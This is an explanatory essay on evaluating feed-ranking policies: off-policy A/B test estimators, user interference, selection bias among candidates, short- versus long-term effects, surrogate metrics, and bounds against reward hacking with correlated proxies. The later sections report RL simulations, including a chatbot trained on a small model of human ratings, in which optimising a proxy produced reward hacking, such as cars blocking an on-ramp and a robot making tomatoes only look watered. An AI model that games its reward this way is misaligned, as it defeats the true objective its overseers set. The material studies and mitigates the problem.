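Importance weighting can also make live tests more precise. The usual comparison of the two groups' averages doesn't account for which items each policy chose. Most candidates are small revisions of the deployed policy, so the two policies would often show a user the same post. In those cases, the user's reaction adds noise to the comparison without measuring any difference between the policies.

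Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, a method they first circulated in 2025, reduce the influence of such cases. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, reaches a closely related formula by treating the whole test as one policy that uses the candidate with probability *p* and the deployed policy otherwise:

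difference ≈ (1/*n*) Σ [(*c*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) / (*p* *c*ᵢ + (1 − *p*) *d*ᵢ)] × *y*ᵢ

Suppose a company tests the example's two policies live on 1,000 impressions, split equally. The ordinary comparison gives every click in the candidate group a weight of +2 and every click in the other group −2. Jeunen's formula gives a click on A a weight of −0.46 and a click on B +0.86, whichever group it came from. If the click rates are the same as in the log, the standard error falls from about 0.020 to 0.007, and the confidence interval around a measured gain of 0.015 would just exclude zero.

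Jeunen proves that the new estimate never has a higher variance than the ordinary one, provided the analyst also subtracts the best constant β. For each item, the average squared weight falls by

*c* × *d* / [*p*(1 − *p*) × (*p* *c* + (1 − *p*) *d*)²]

which can't be negative. It is zero only when one of the policies never shows the item, so the gain comes entirely from items that both might show.

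The reduction in variance depends on how similar the two policies are. In simulations with ten items, Sakhi and colleagues reduced the variance about 19-fold for two very similar policies, 2.8-fold for a less similar pair and 1.13-fold for a very different pair. If a survey asked about single recommendations, a 19-fold reduction would cut the number of answers needed per group in the earlier satisfaction example from 113,000 to about 6,000. This could make survey-based guardrails far more practical, although it wouldn't correct for who chooses to answer.

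The best split of users may also be unequal. Jeunen simulated a cautious deployed policy that showed one item 95% of the time and a candidate that spread half of its recommendations evenly over 100 items. Giving the candidate 81% of the traffic reduced the variance by 18% compared with an equal split. But most people in the test would then get the untried policy.

Both methods require the probability that each policy, including the one the user didn't get, would show each item. Companies often have to estimate these probabilities, and errors can bias the result. Sakhi and colleagues therefore designed a version that relies less on the weights when they are likely to be wrong. It still beat the ordinary comparison when outcomes depended on up to 32 recommendations in a row, though by less than with short sequences. For feeds, Jeunen replaces the item probabilities with the chance that a user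 sees each item. In a simulated feed of 25 items, this method was noisier than an ordinary test when the policies differed a lot, unless it also subtracted a separate constant for each position. Neither paper tested its method on live users, and Jeunen warns against reading the simulated gains as forecasts.

### Users who affect one another

Sakhi and colleagues assume that one user's recommendations don't affect another user's behaviour, as the ordinary comparison does too. On a social network that is rarely true. Let μ(policy, share) be the average outcome for people on a given policy when a given share of all users has the candidate. With an equal split, a test measures

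μ(candidate, ½) − μ(deployed, ½)

but launching the candidate for everyone changes the outcome by

μ(candidate, 1) − μ(deployed, 0)

Suppose a candidate policy gets people to comment more, which adds 0.3 minutes a day to their own use. Their comments also send notifications to friends, which would add another 0.4 minutes per person if everyone had the candidate. During the test, people in both groups get about half of those notifications and gain 0.2 minutes from them, so this gain cancels out when the groups are compared. The test therefore measures a gain of 0.3 minutes, while a full launch would add 0.7.

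Interference can also make a worthless change look good. Suppose creators have time to answer only 1,000 comments a day. A candidate that puts its users' comments at the top of creators' inboxes might win those users 600 answers, leaving 400 for the other group. The test would show a 50% advantage, but after launch all users would compete for the same 1,000 answers, and the average user would gain nothing.

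Greater precision only narrows the interval around the wrong quantity. Corrections for interference can add noise. In a simulation by Sakhi and colleagues, one such method had larger errors than the ordinary comparison, although the simulation had no interference between users for it to correct. Assigning whole communities to one policy, as in the suggested test of chronological feeds, would also reduce interference, with the same loss of precision.

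### The luckiest candidate

The more candidates a company tests, the more luck is likely to inflate the top result. Suppose it tests 40 candidates that are all as good as the deployed policy, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.1% for each estimated effect. On average, the highest-scoring candidate will appear 0.22% better than the deployed policy, and there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate will show a statistically significant gain.

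Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, though by less than it seems. If true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimates have a standard error of σ, then

expected true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When τ and σ are both 0.1%, the highest measured gain among 40 candidates will average 0.31%, and only half of that is real. The same selection affects guardrails, because a candidate that barely passed one may have been lucky, and its true harm may be above the limit.

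In one case, Letham and Bakshy tested 40 policies live, and their published procedure ends by returning the best one observed. Their statistical model reduces the bias from selecting a lucky winner because it estimates each policy's performance partly from the results of similar policies, so a single lucky result counts for less. Testing the winner again on new users would give an unbiased estimate, since the luck in the first test doesn't carry over.

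But a second test can't correct a misleading metric. Suppose half of the variation in candidates' true effects on clicks comes from better recommendations and half from more tempting headlines. Choosing the candidate with the most clicks then selects for both equally. The second test would correctly lower the estimated gain from 0.31% to about 0.15%, but on average half of that gain would still come from the headlines, because they tempt new users just as much.

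## When the goal is months away and the test lasts weeks

Facebook once tested sending some people only the notifications it considered relevant to them. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites the test as one of several public cases in which a change had opposite effects in the short and long run, but doesn't give the size of either effect or the month in which the difference changed sign.

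An ordinary test would probably have led Facebook to reject the change. According to a 2019 survey of 13 organisations, most online experiments last two weeks or less. A team that stopped after two weeks would have seen only the loss, and a floor on engagement like the one Facebook applied to some ranking changes would have ruled this one out.

A plausible explanation is that even a pointless notification gets some people to open the app, so sending fewer reduces visits immediately. The benefit comes later, as people learn that a notification is usually worth opening. Suppose the control group gets ten notifications a day and opens 10% of them, which produces one visit a day. The other group gets four a day and opens 20% of them at first. That rate rises gradually towards 30%, reaching 25% after three months.

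| Invented results | Share opened | Visits per day | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| After two weeks | 21% | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| After three months | 25% | 1.00 | 0 |
| After a year | 29.4% | 1.18 | +0.18 |

A team that averaged visits over the whole experiment would see a loss until about the seventh month, because the early losses would still outweigh the later gains.

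The way a company randomises can also hide this kind of learning. Meta (2022) described an Instagram experiment that dropped each eligible notification with 50% probability. Engineers used the data to train a neural network that predicts how much a daily digest affects each user. Comparing sent with dropped notifications shows the effect of a single notification. But everyone in such a test gets a similar mixture of notifications, so the comparison can't show how people would treat them after a year of getting only good ones.

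### How often effects change sign

Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts didn't consider reversals a common problem. Microsoft, for example, reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

There is little evidence behind this consensus. Long experiments are expensive, and companies tend to end tests early when the first results are very good or very bad, so a change that does badly in its first week rarely gets the chance to recover. The workshop's participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce, but they also thought published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories.

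They did agree that reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content. Safety teams often propose changes of this kind. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered total watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually raised it. Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users, who at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

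These cases don't prove that every safety change eventually makes up for the engagement it loses. Facebook decided against its stronger demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world" because sessions fell in the test. Sessions might have recovered after some months or stayed lower permanently.

Even when an effect keeps its sign, its size can change enough to affect a decision. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting. The badges raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. For example, workshop participants said that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test captures only about 28% of it. Other things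 being equal, detecting this smaller effect takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full one.

### Keeping an old policy running

A company can measure slow effects with a holdout. If the holdout stays on policy 0 while everyone else moves through policies 1 to *n*, then

cumulative effect = (outcome under policy *n*) − (outcome in the holdout)

where the company measures both at the same time.

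This result can differ from the sum of the launch tests. Suppose four launches each appear to raise use by 0.5%, or about 2% in total, but the holdout shows a gain of only 1.2%. Some of the effects may have faded, lucky test results may have inflated the estimates, or two launches may have attracted the same extra visits. The holdout measures the total but doesn't show which of these happened or which launch was responsible.

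Facebook also gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer "quality terms", the parts that account for a post's quality. The terms that mattered most concerned clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After one month, this group was more active by most measures, with around 0.4% more impressions. After two years, it was less active than other users. A team that looked only at the first month might have removed the terms for everyone.

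A holdout requires engineers to keep old code working, and the people in it miss out if the new policies are better. The baseline also slowly changes if the old policy's prediction models keep learning from data that the new policies produce. Engineers can freeze them, but then the models go stale in a way they wouldn't have if the company had kept using them.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor check them. Publishing the results would help outsiders most if they included a measure of what users gain.

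A company can measure how a long-running change affects the value users place on its product. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used a nine-year experiment in which a random group of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. It estimated how much people valued Facebook by having them consider giving it up, with incentives to state the value truthfully. Across 53,083 users, that value did not differ significantly between people who saw ads and people who didn't. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and the experiment tested ads rather than ranking. But the method could also show whether years of ranking changes had made a feed more valuable to its users.

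### Surrogate metrics

Companies never run a year-long test on most candidates, so they predict the long-run effect from a surrogate metric. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same outcome, such as the first week's effect on daily use. The workshop's participants thought this was often hard to improve on, although it would have led to the wrong conclusion about Facebook's notifications.

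A surrogate index combines several early measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome. For example, an analyst might use past data to build a model that predicts from one week of a user's activity whether they will still be active in six months. In a new test, the model makes this prediction for every user in both groups, and the difference between the average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

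The estimate is reliable only under strict conditions. The candidate must affect the long-run outcome only through the surrogate. If *S* is the surrogate and *Y* the long-run outcome, then for every value *s*,

average *Y* when *S* = *s*, under the candidate = average *Y* when *S* = *s*, under the deployed policy

For first-week clicks to work as a surrogate for retention, two otherwise similar people who clicked equally often that week must be equally likely to stay, whichever policy they had. The past data must also show how changing first-week clicks affects retention, rather than just which kinds of people click often, and this relationship must still hold in the new test.

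Correlation between users doesn't establish any of this. People with a lot of free time click more this week and are more likely to be around in six months, so clicks predict staying even if they do nothing to cause it. In this invented example, half of the users are light users and half are heavy users, and the candidate gets everyone to click once more per day by using misleading headlines:

| | Clicks per day, deployed policy | Clicks per day, candidate | Active after six months, deployed policy | Active after six months, candidate |
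|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 2 | 3 | 50% | 46% |
| Heavy users | 10 | 11 | 90% | 86% |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 70% | 66% |

Under the deployed policy, heavy users click eight more times a day than light users and are 40 percentage points more likely to stay, or five points per extra daily click. An analyst using that relationship would predict that the candidate raises retention by five points, but it lowers retention by four. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Clicks and retention are just as strongly correlated across users under the candidate, so checking the correlation again after the launch wouldn't reveal the problem.

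Knowing the true causal effect of a click wouldn't be enough either. Suppose each extra click really does make people one point more likely to stay, because some clicks lead to something good, but misleading headlines also cost five points of trust. Then

effect on staying = (1 extra click × 1 point) − 5 points = −4 points

and an analyst who knew only the effect of clicks would still predict a gain. To get the sign right, the surrogate has to include something that reflects the lost trust, such as how quickly people leave the page after clicking, or their answers to satisfaction surveys.

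Surrogates can also make a wrong answer look precise. With 10,000 users per group, the predictions in this example give a 95% interval of +4.4 to +5.6 points. Waiting six months and counting who stayed gives a wider interval, −5.3 to −2.7 points, but it contains the true effect. The surrogate interval is narrower because predictions vary less between users than real outcomes do, and because it doesn't account for the possibility that the conditions are false.

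A change to a ranking policy nearly always breaks the first condition to some extent, because the company leaves the change in place after the test. What people see in the fourth month affects whether they stay in the sixth, and their behaviour in the first week can't fully account for that effect.

### Learning from past experiments

A better way to choose a proxy is to check whether the changes that raised clicks in past experiments also raised retention, rather than whether people who click more also stay longer. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) sets out a statistical framework for this. It treats each past A/B test as one observation, with an effect on the proxy and an effect on the long-run outcome, and uses the relationship between the two effects to choose a proxy, or a weighted combination of several, for the next test.

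The paper distinguishes a change's true effect from the effect that a test happens to measure, because the two measurements in a test share their noise. If chance puts slightly more heavy users in the candidate group, that group will have more clicks in the first week and more active users in the sixth month, even if the candidate does nothing. An analyst who fits a straight line through the measured effects gets a slope of

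[cov(true short-run effects, true long-run effects) + cov(short-run noise, long-run noise)] / [var(true short-run effects) + var(short-run noise)]

where var is the variance and cov the covariance. The slope the analyst wants leaves out both noise terms.

Suppose the true short-run effects have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with the true long-run effects, so the true slope is −0.5 and raising the proxy usually harms the long-run outcome. If the short-run noise also has a variance of 1, and its covariance with the long-run noise is 0.8, the fitted slope is (−0.5 + 0.8)/(1 + 1) = +0.15. The company would then choose this proxy expecting it to help, and more experiments of the same size would only make it more confident in the wrong slope.

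Analysts can see this bias by shuffling the group labels within each experiment. The shuffled experiments have no true effects, but the proxy and the outcome still appear strongly related. There are several ways to reduce the bias:

| Method | Slope in the example |
|---|---|
| Fit a line through the measured effects | +0.15 |
| Run experiments with ten times as many users | −0.38 |
| Estimate the noise and subtract it | −0.5 |
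| Split each experiment into two random halves | −0.5 |

Subtracting the noise gives (0.3 − 0.8)/(2 − 1). To remove the noise in practice, the analyst splits each experiment's users into two halves, then divides the covariance between the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other by the covariance between the short-run effects in the two halves. The halves contain different people, so chance differences in one are unrelated to those in the other. With enough experiments, this removes the noise from both the numerator and the denominator.

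The main obstacle is a shortage of long experiments to learn from. A company needs at least as many as its surrogate index has measures, and the ones it has may not resemble the next candidate. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking test. A surrogate can also stop working once teams aim for it. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past tests, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day 7 activity without much effect on day 60 activity.

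A company can also check whether a proxy leads to the same decisions as the long-run outcome, without estimating the slope. Sigerson and colleagues report that researchers at Netflix did this with 200 A/B tests and found that the decision at two weeks would match the one at two months in 95% of them.

This result supports short tests, but ten of the 200 decisions would still change. If companies reject most candidates under either rule, those ten could be a large share of the decisions to launch. Facebook's notification test also shows that two months may be too short to count as the long run. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so a 5% disagreement rate would change at least 500 decisions a year. Some of these would probably concern content-quality changes, whose effects are most likely to reverse.

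Practitioners also have rules of thumb about which behaviours predict that people will stay. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) records the view, from an earlier industry workshop, that more active behaviours, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, are usually better predictors than quick reactions. The paper cites YouTube's 2012 move from clicks to watch time, which YouTube reported had raised long-term retention. But ranking by behaviours that predict retention serves the company's objective more directly than the user's.

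### A reward that pointed the wrong way

Slow outcomes are even more inconvenient for systems that learn from each user's reaction as they run. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option suits each kind of user while still trying options whose results are uncertain. Their bandit chose among about five push messages for users of a large online marketplace. The marketplace wanted conversions, meaning valuable actions such as a purchase or a booking, within 30 days. In one of their simulations, a 14-day feedback delay kept the bandit from settling on a good policy within 60 days, so waiting 30 days for feedback was impractical.

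The deployed system instead used a same-day signal as its reward. Users with a higher signal were more likely to convert, but across messages, the rank correlation between average reward and average conversion rate was about −0.8. The bandit was therefore learning to prefer the messages that converted worst. Measuring the reward over a longer period made the correlation positive.

Lee and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation. Five messages had conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%, and the proxy gave the largest bonus to the worst one. Across users, the proxy still had a correlation of +0.77 with conversion. But a policy that maximised the proxy chose the 10% message every time, converting half as many people as choosing at random and a third as many as always sending the best message.

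The comparison between messages applies the logic of past experiments on a small scale, with each message as a treatment, but there are only five. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would still occur by chance about one time in 15, so Lee and colleagues treat the result as a warning rather than proof. Under their protocol, a team starts with this check, then determines whether it needs a contextual bandit at all, whether the bandit can learn from the reward quickly enough, whether the confidence intervals are correct and how long the team must wait for a trustworthy result.

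The team used importance weighting and a doubly robust estimator on a log in which each message had roughly equal probability of being chosen. With five messages, a deterministic new policy matches the logged choice only about a fifth of the time, which leaves little data for evaluating it. With correct confidence intervals, no candidate reward produced a policy that clearly beat the deployed one.

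Analysts often measure uncertainty by resampling the data many times and calculating the estimate for each resample. The middle 95% of those estimates gives a reasonable interval. An interval for their *average* is far too narrow, because it keeps shrinking as the computer draws more resamples, even though nobody has collected more data. Lee and colleagues found that a badly calculated interval could make every candidate look significantly better. With the correct interval, the log couldn't establish that the candidates were better, though they may have been.

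The team later ran a live test with five messages, using a reward that the protocol had favoured and assigning messages at random for 10% of the traffic. In the random data, a one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. In one group of users, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment. But the main business outcome did not detectably improve.

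Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too similar in the group that produced most conversions, since no reward can help much when every option works equally well. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence for the apparent reversal at 25 days, because the ranking of nearly equal messages is mostly noise. The 43% gain comes from an exploratory analysis of one subgroup. The test also didn't assign users at random to the old reward or the new one, so it can't show that changing the reward improved anything. The strongest argument for the protocol is that it flagged a doubtful reward without a month's wait for conversions.

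### Pinterest removes variety from its home feed

A feed can produce the same kind of reversal within two weeks. In April 2026 Pinterest, where people save images and ideas for later, described a test that removed the part of its home feed that keeps recommendations varied. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Short-term vs long-term engagement*, which quotes the company's post, saves rose on the first day, but the effect on saves was negative by the second week. Time spent had fallen by over 2% after the first week.

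The component that Pinterest removed used a determinantal point process, a method that scores sets of posts instead of single posts. For two posts with quality scores *q*₁ and *q*₂ and a similarity of *s* between 0 and 1, the method gives the pair a score of

*q*₁² × *q*₂² × (1 − *s*²)

Suppose someone likes pasta recipes. Two nearly identical recipes, each with a quality of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other, score 0.19 as a pair. One of those recipes and a garden design with a quality of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to the recipe score 0.36. The method therefore selects the garden design over the second recipe, though the user is less likely to save it.

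Removing the method could raise saves at first because each place in the feed then goes to the post with the best individual prediction. The tenth pasta recipe may still do well on Monday, but by the following week the user may be tired of pasta. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest explaining that people usually open the home feed without a strong intention, so what they see strongly influences how they browse, and that visually repetitive content is less engaging.

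The ranking system may have made the problem worse by learning from its own narrower feed, since a feed full of pasta gives no evidence that the user also likes gardens. Pinterest's result doesn't separate this feedback from simple boredom. Boredom might pass if the company restored variety for a few days, but a model that no longer reflected the user's other interests would need new data.

A three-day test would have favoured removing the component, but a month-long one would probably have favoured keeping it. The two-week average could favour either choice, depending on the size of the initial gain, so a team would need to look at each day separately. YouTube found a slow effect in the same direction when it added variety to its home page, also with a determinantal point process. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

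Pinterest describes the later losses as a reduction in users' long-term satisfaction, but its published figure is for time spent, which can also fall because people find what they want sooner. That explanation is less likely here because saves also fell, and people who found good ideas faster would presumably have saved at least as many.

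## What can be guaranteed relative to the deployed policy

Before a launch, a platform wants to know that a gain on the proxy doesn't come with a loss in the true objective. Recent work on reinforcement learning offers some guarantees of this kind, which depend on how closely the proxy tracks true value under the deployed policy and how much the candidate policy differs from the deployed one.

### A definition of reward hacking

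Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose proxies. A designer pictures typical behaviour and picks a measure that goes along with the true objective there. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys. The paper therefore calls a measure a correlated proxy if its correlation with true value is above zero under the deployed policy (the paper's "base policy"):

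*r* = average of [(proxy − its mean) / σ] × [(true value − *M*) / *V*]

The average is over everything the deployed policy shows. σ is the proxy's standard deviation, and *M* and *V* are the mean and standard deviation of true value. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the deployed policy.

The definition leaves out measures that never tracked the true objective, since optimising those is just a mistake. It also allows a proxy to be badly wrong about things the deployed policy rarely shows, which is where most of the trouble comes from. In this invented feed, the trouble comes from 1% of posts:

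| | Friends' posts | News | Outrage bait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share under the deployed policy | 50% | 49% | 1% | |
| Engagement | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.52 |
| True value to the user | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1.45 |

The standard deviations are about 0.56 for engagement and 0.67 for true value, and the correlation is about 0.37. Engagement is therefore a correlated proxy, although a weak one. An all-bait feed has the highest engagement, 4, but a true value of −3. The best feed for users is all news, with a true value of 2, but the platform can't see the true values in the bottom row of the table.

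### A lower bound on the true gain

If *z* is the candidate's gain on the proxy, in units of σ, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in true value) / *V* ≥ (1/*r*) × [*z* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

The last term is a penalty for changing what users see. χ² (chi-squared) compares each item's share *c* under the candidate with its share *d* under the deployed policy:

χ² = Σ *c*²/*d* − 1

The χ² divergence is zero when the candidate policy is the same as the deployed policy, and it grows quickly when the candidate relies on items the deployed policy rarely shows. An all-news feed has a χ² of 1/0.49 − 1, or about 1.04, while an all-bait feed has a χ² of 99.

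The proof subtracts *r* times the standardised true value from the standardised proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which averages zero under the deployed policy and has a variance of 1 − *r*². The average error can change under the candidate, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to √(1 − *r*²) × √χ². The proxy's gain can therefore exceed *r* times the true gain by at most that amount, and rearranging gives the bound.

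Dividing by *r* does not favour poor proxies. A gain of *z* on the proxy requires a χ² of at least *z*², so the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain when *r* is small.

Chatbot developers use a similar penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train a model on predicted human ratings. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of *c*/*d*, so it penalizes extreme changes less. Between the all-news feed and the all-bait feed, it rises from 0.71 to 4.6, about sixfold, while the square root of χ² rises nearly tenfold.

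The usual KL penalty also compares the choices two policies make in the same situation, and does not account for how those choices change the situations that follow. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the original by this measure, but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply χ² to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. A feed has the same problem if a few more political posts per session lead people to follow more political accounts, whose posts then fill later sessions.

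### Five simulations

The researchers tested their penalty in five environments, none of which is a social media feed. In each, they built a plausible stand-in for the deployed policy, such as a standard model of human driving.

| Environment | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Total commuting time |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Includes it |
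| Glucose | Emphasises the cost of insulin | Patient's health |
| Chatbot | Small model of human ratings | Larger model of human ratings |
| Tomato-watering robot | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes that are watered |

Optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking every time. The self-driving cars blocked a motorway's on-ramp, which let traffic on the motorway move faster while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. These are the median true scores over five runs, and higher is better:

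| Environment | Deployed policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

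The policy trained with the χ² penalty outperformed the deployed one in all five environments. It closed about 85% of the gap between the deployed policy and one trained on the true objective in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. The researchers didn't train the chatbot on its "true" objective, itself a model, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

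These scores are somewhat inflated because each method was scored at the penalty strength that did best on the true objective, which a platform couldn't observe. The environments also leave out creators who change what they post when the ranking changes.

### The worst case that fits the data

Many sets of true values have the same *M*, *V* and *r*. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) ask which of these sets would be worst for a given candidate. Their max-min method chooses the policy whose worst case is best. They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting true value into two parts gives the same answer in a few steps.

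Let *P* be the proxy after subtracting its mean and dividing by σ. Any true value that fits the data has the form

true value = *M* + *V* × [*rP* + √(1 − *r*²) × *U*]

where *U* is everything about true value that the proxy doesn't explain. Under the deployed policy, *U* has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with *P*. Nothing else is known about it.

Importance weighting, which multiplies each item by *c*/*d*, gives the candidate's average:

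candidate's true value = *M* + *V* × [*rz* + √(1 − *r*²) × average of (*c*/*d*) × *U*]

The ratio *c*/*d* can be split as well, into 1 + *zP* + a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Because *U* has a mean of zero and no correlation with *P*, only the remainder affects the last average. The remainder has a variance of χ² − *z*². The average is lowest when *U* is exactly opposed to the remainder, and it then equals −√(χ² − *z*²). Therefore

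guaranteed true value = *M* + *V* × [*rz* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *z*²)]

Since this is the exact worst case, no bound that uses the same information can be higher, including the earlier one.

For the all-news feed, *z* is 0.86 and χ² is 1.04. The expression in brackets is 0.315 − 0.507 = −0.192, and multiplying by *V* gives −0.13. The guaranteed value is about 1.32, although the feed's true value is 2.

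The guarantee is this low because the engagement data are also consistent with very different true values. With three kinds of post, exactly two sets of true values fit the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation. In the real set, friends' posts are worth 1, news 2 and bait −3. In the other, friends' posts are worth 1.44, news 1.32 and bait 8.08. If bait were worth that much, switching to all news would make users worse off.

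A more cautious candidate changes each share in proportion to engagement:

new share = old share × [1 + 0.358 × (engagement − average engagement)]

This gives about 40.7% friends' posts, 57.4% news and 1.9% bait. The number 0.358 only sets the size of the shift.

| Feed | Engagement | True value | Guaranteed, earlier bound | Guaranteed, max-min bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
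| All bait | 4.00 | −3.00 | −7.35 | −3.00 |
| All news | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Small shift | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.475 | 1.50 |

For the small shift, the max-min bound equals the true value. When shares change exactly in proportion to the proxy, *z*² equals χ², so the remainder is zero and *U* can do no harm. The earlier bound guarantees only about half the gain, as it does for any weak proxy.

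Both bounds nevertheless agree on which candidates are guaranteed to be improvements. Let ρ be the correlation, under the deployed policy, between an item's engagement and its ratio *c*/*d*. This equals *z*/√χ². For a candidate that gains on the proxy, either bound on the gain is above zero exactly when

*r*² + ρ² > 1

With an *r* of 0.37, ρ must be above 0.93, so nearly all of the change in what people see has to follow engagement. The all-news feed has a ρ of 0.85, so it fails this condition. If *r* were 0.9, a ρ of 0.44 would be enough. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the proxy gain, so a larger gain in engagement doesn't help a feed meet it.

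A policy can also be guaranteed to improve the average and still make changes that people would object to. If the platform continues in the same direction until no friends' posts are left, the feed is 94.2% news and 5.8% bait. The max-min method would choose this policy, which has a guaranteed value of 1.71. It is better for the average user, but it shows nearly six times as much outrage bait as the deployed policy.

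Liu and colleagues tested the max-min method in the same five environments, where it had better worst-case scores than the earlier method and was competitive on the true objective. They also tried a version that assumes true value is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, much like a value model with untrusted weights. Ruling out other objectives made this version less pessimistic, but its performance declined when the true objective depended on a feature it had left out.

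### What the deployed policy's mean adds

In the max-min formula, *M* is added to every candidate's score and *V* multiplies every bracket by the same positive number, so neither changes which candidate comes first. A company that learns that its deployed policy has a true mean of 1.45 rather than 0.5 should still choose the same candidate, as long as *r* is the same.

Knowing *M* turns a bound on improvement into a bound on absolute performance. The all-news feed could be as much as 0.13 worse than the deployed policy, so its value is at least 1.32 if *M* is 1.45, but the guarantee is only 0.37 if *M* is 0.5. If the company's minimum acceptable value is 1.3, it could launch the all-news feed in the first case, knowing that the result would be acceptable even if it was worse than the deployed policy. Without *M*, the company would know only that the new feed might be worse than the current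 one.

*V* affects the size of a gain or loss but not its sign. Liu and colleagues state their theorem about improvement without *V*, which is correct only if true value is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. On the scale used here, omitting *V* would overstate the all-news feed's possible loss by half.

### Estimating the correlation from surveys

The correlation is harder to obtain than the mean. Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose the best *r*. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose.

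A platform could try to measure it by picking random posts that the deployed policy had shown, asking the people who saw them how worthwhile each post was, and comparing the answers with the engagement it recorded. The same answers would provide *M*, *V* and *r*. The platform would have to compare posts, because a correlation between users' total activity and their general satisfaction doesn't measure how engagement with a post relates to that post's value.

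Rare posts make the correlation hard to estimate from a survey. In the example, engagement equals true value for both friends' posts and news, so a survey with no answers on bait would show a perfect correlation. A survey of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including none. A survey of 2,000 answers would include about 20 on bait, but any number from 11 to 29 would be unremarkable. If half the answers were about friends' posts, the estimated correlation would be about 0.59 with 11 answers on bait and 0.20 with 29.

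Overestimating the correlation is dangerous. With an *r* of 0.59, a feed of 85% news and 15% bait would count as an improvement under both bounds, although it is worth only 1.25. The platform can reduce this risk by asking about rare posts more often and weighting the answers to match the posts' real share. It could also calculate the guarantee using the lowest correlation in the confidence interval.

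Random noise in people's answers is less of a problem than response bias, which can push the estimate in either direction. Noise lowers the measured correlation and raises the measured spread, which together make the guarantee more pessimistic than necessary but still valid.

The result also applies only to the objective in the survey question. Facebook asked users whether posts were bad for the world, and posts with high engagement could tend to get worse ratings on that question even if they were usually worthwhile for the people reading them.

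### Posts the deployed policy never shows

Both guarantees require that the candidate show only things the deployed policy sometimes shows. A post that never appeared doesn't affect *M*, *V* or *r*, so they put no limit on its true value. If a new format took up 1% of the feed and had a true value of −1,000, it would lower the average by about 10, and nobody could have foreseen this from the deployed policy's data.

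Very rare posts are nearly as bad. Raising a post's share of impressions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 0.01²/0.0001 = 1 to χ². In the example, this could lower the guaranteed value by about 0.6, more than twice the largest gain that the max-min bound can guarantee.

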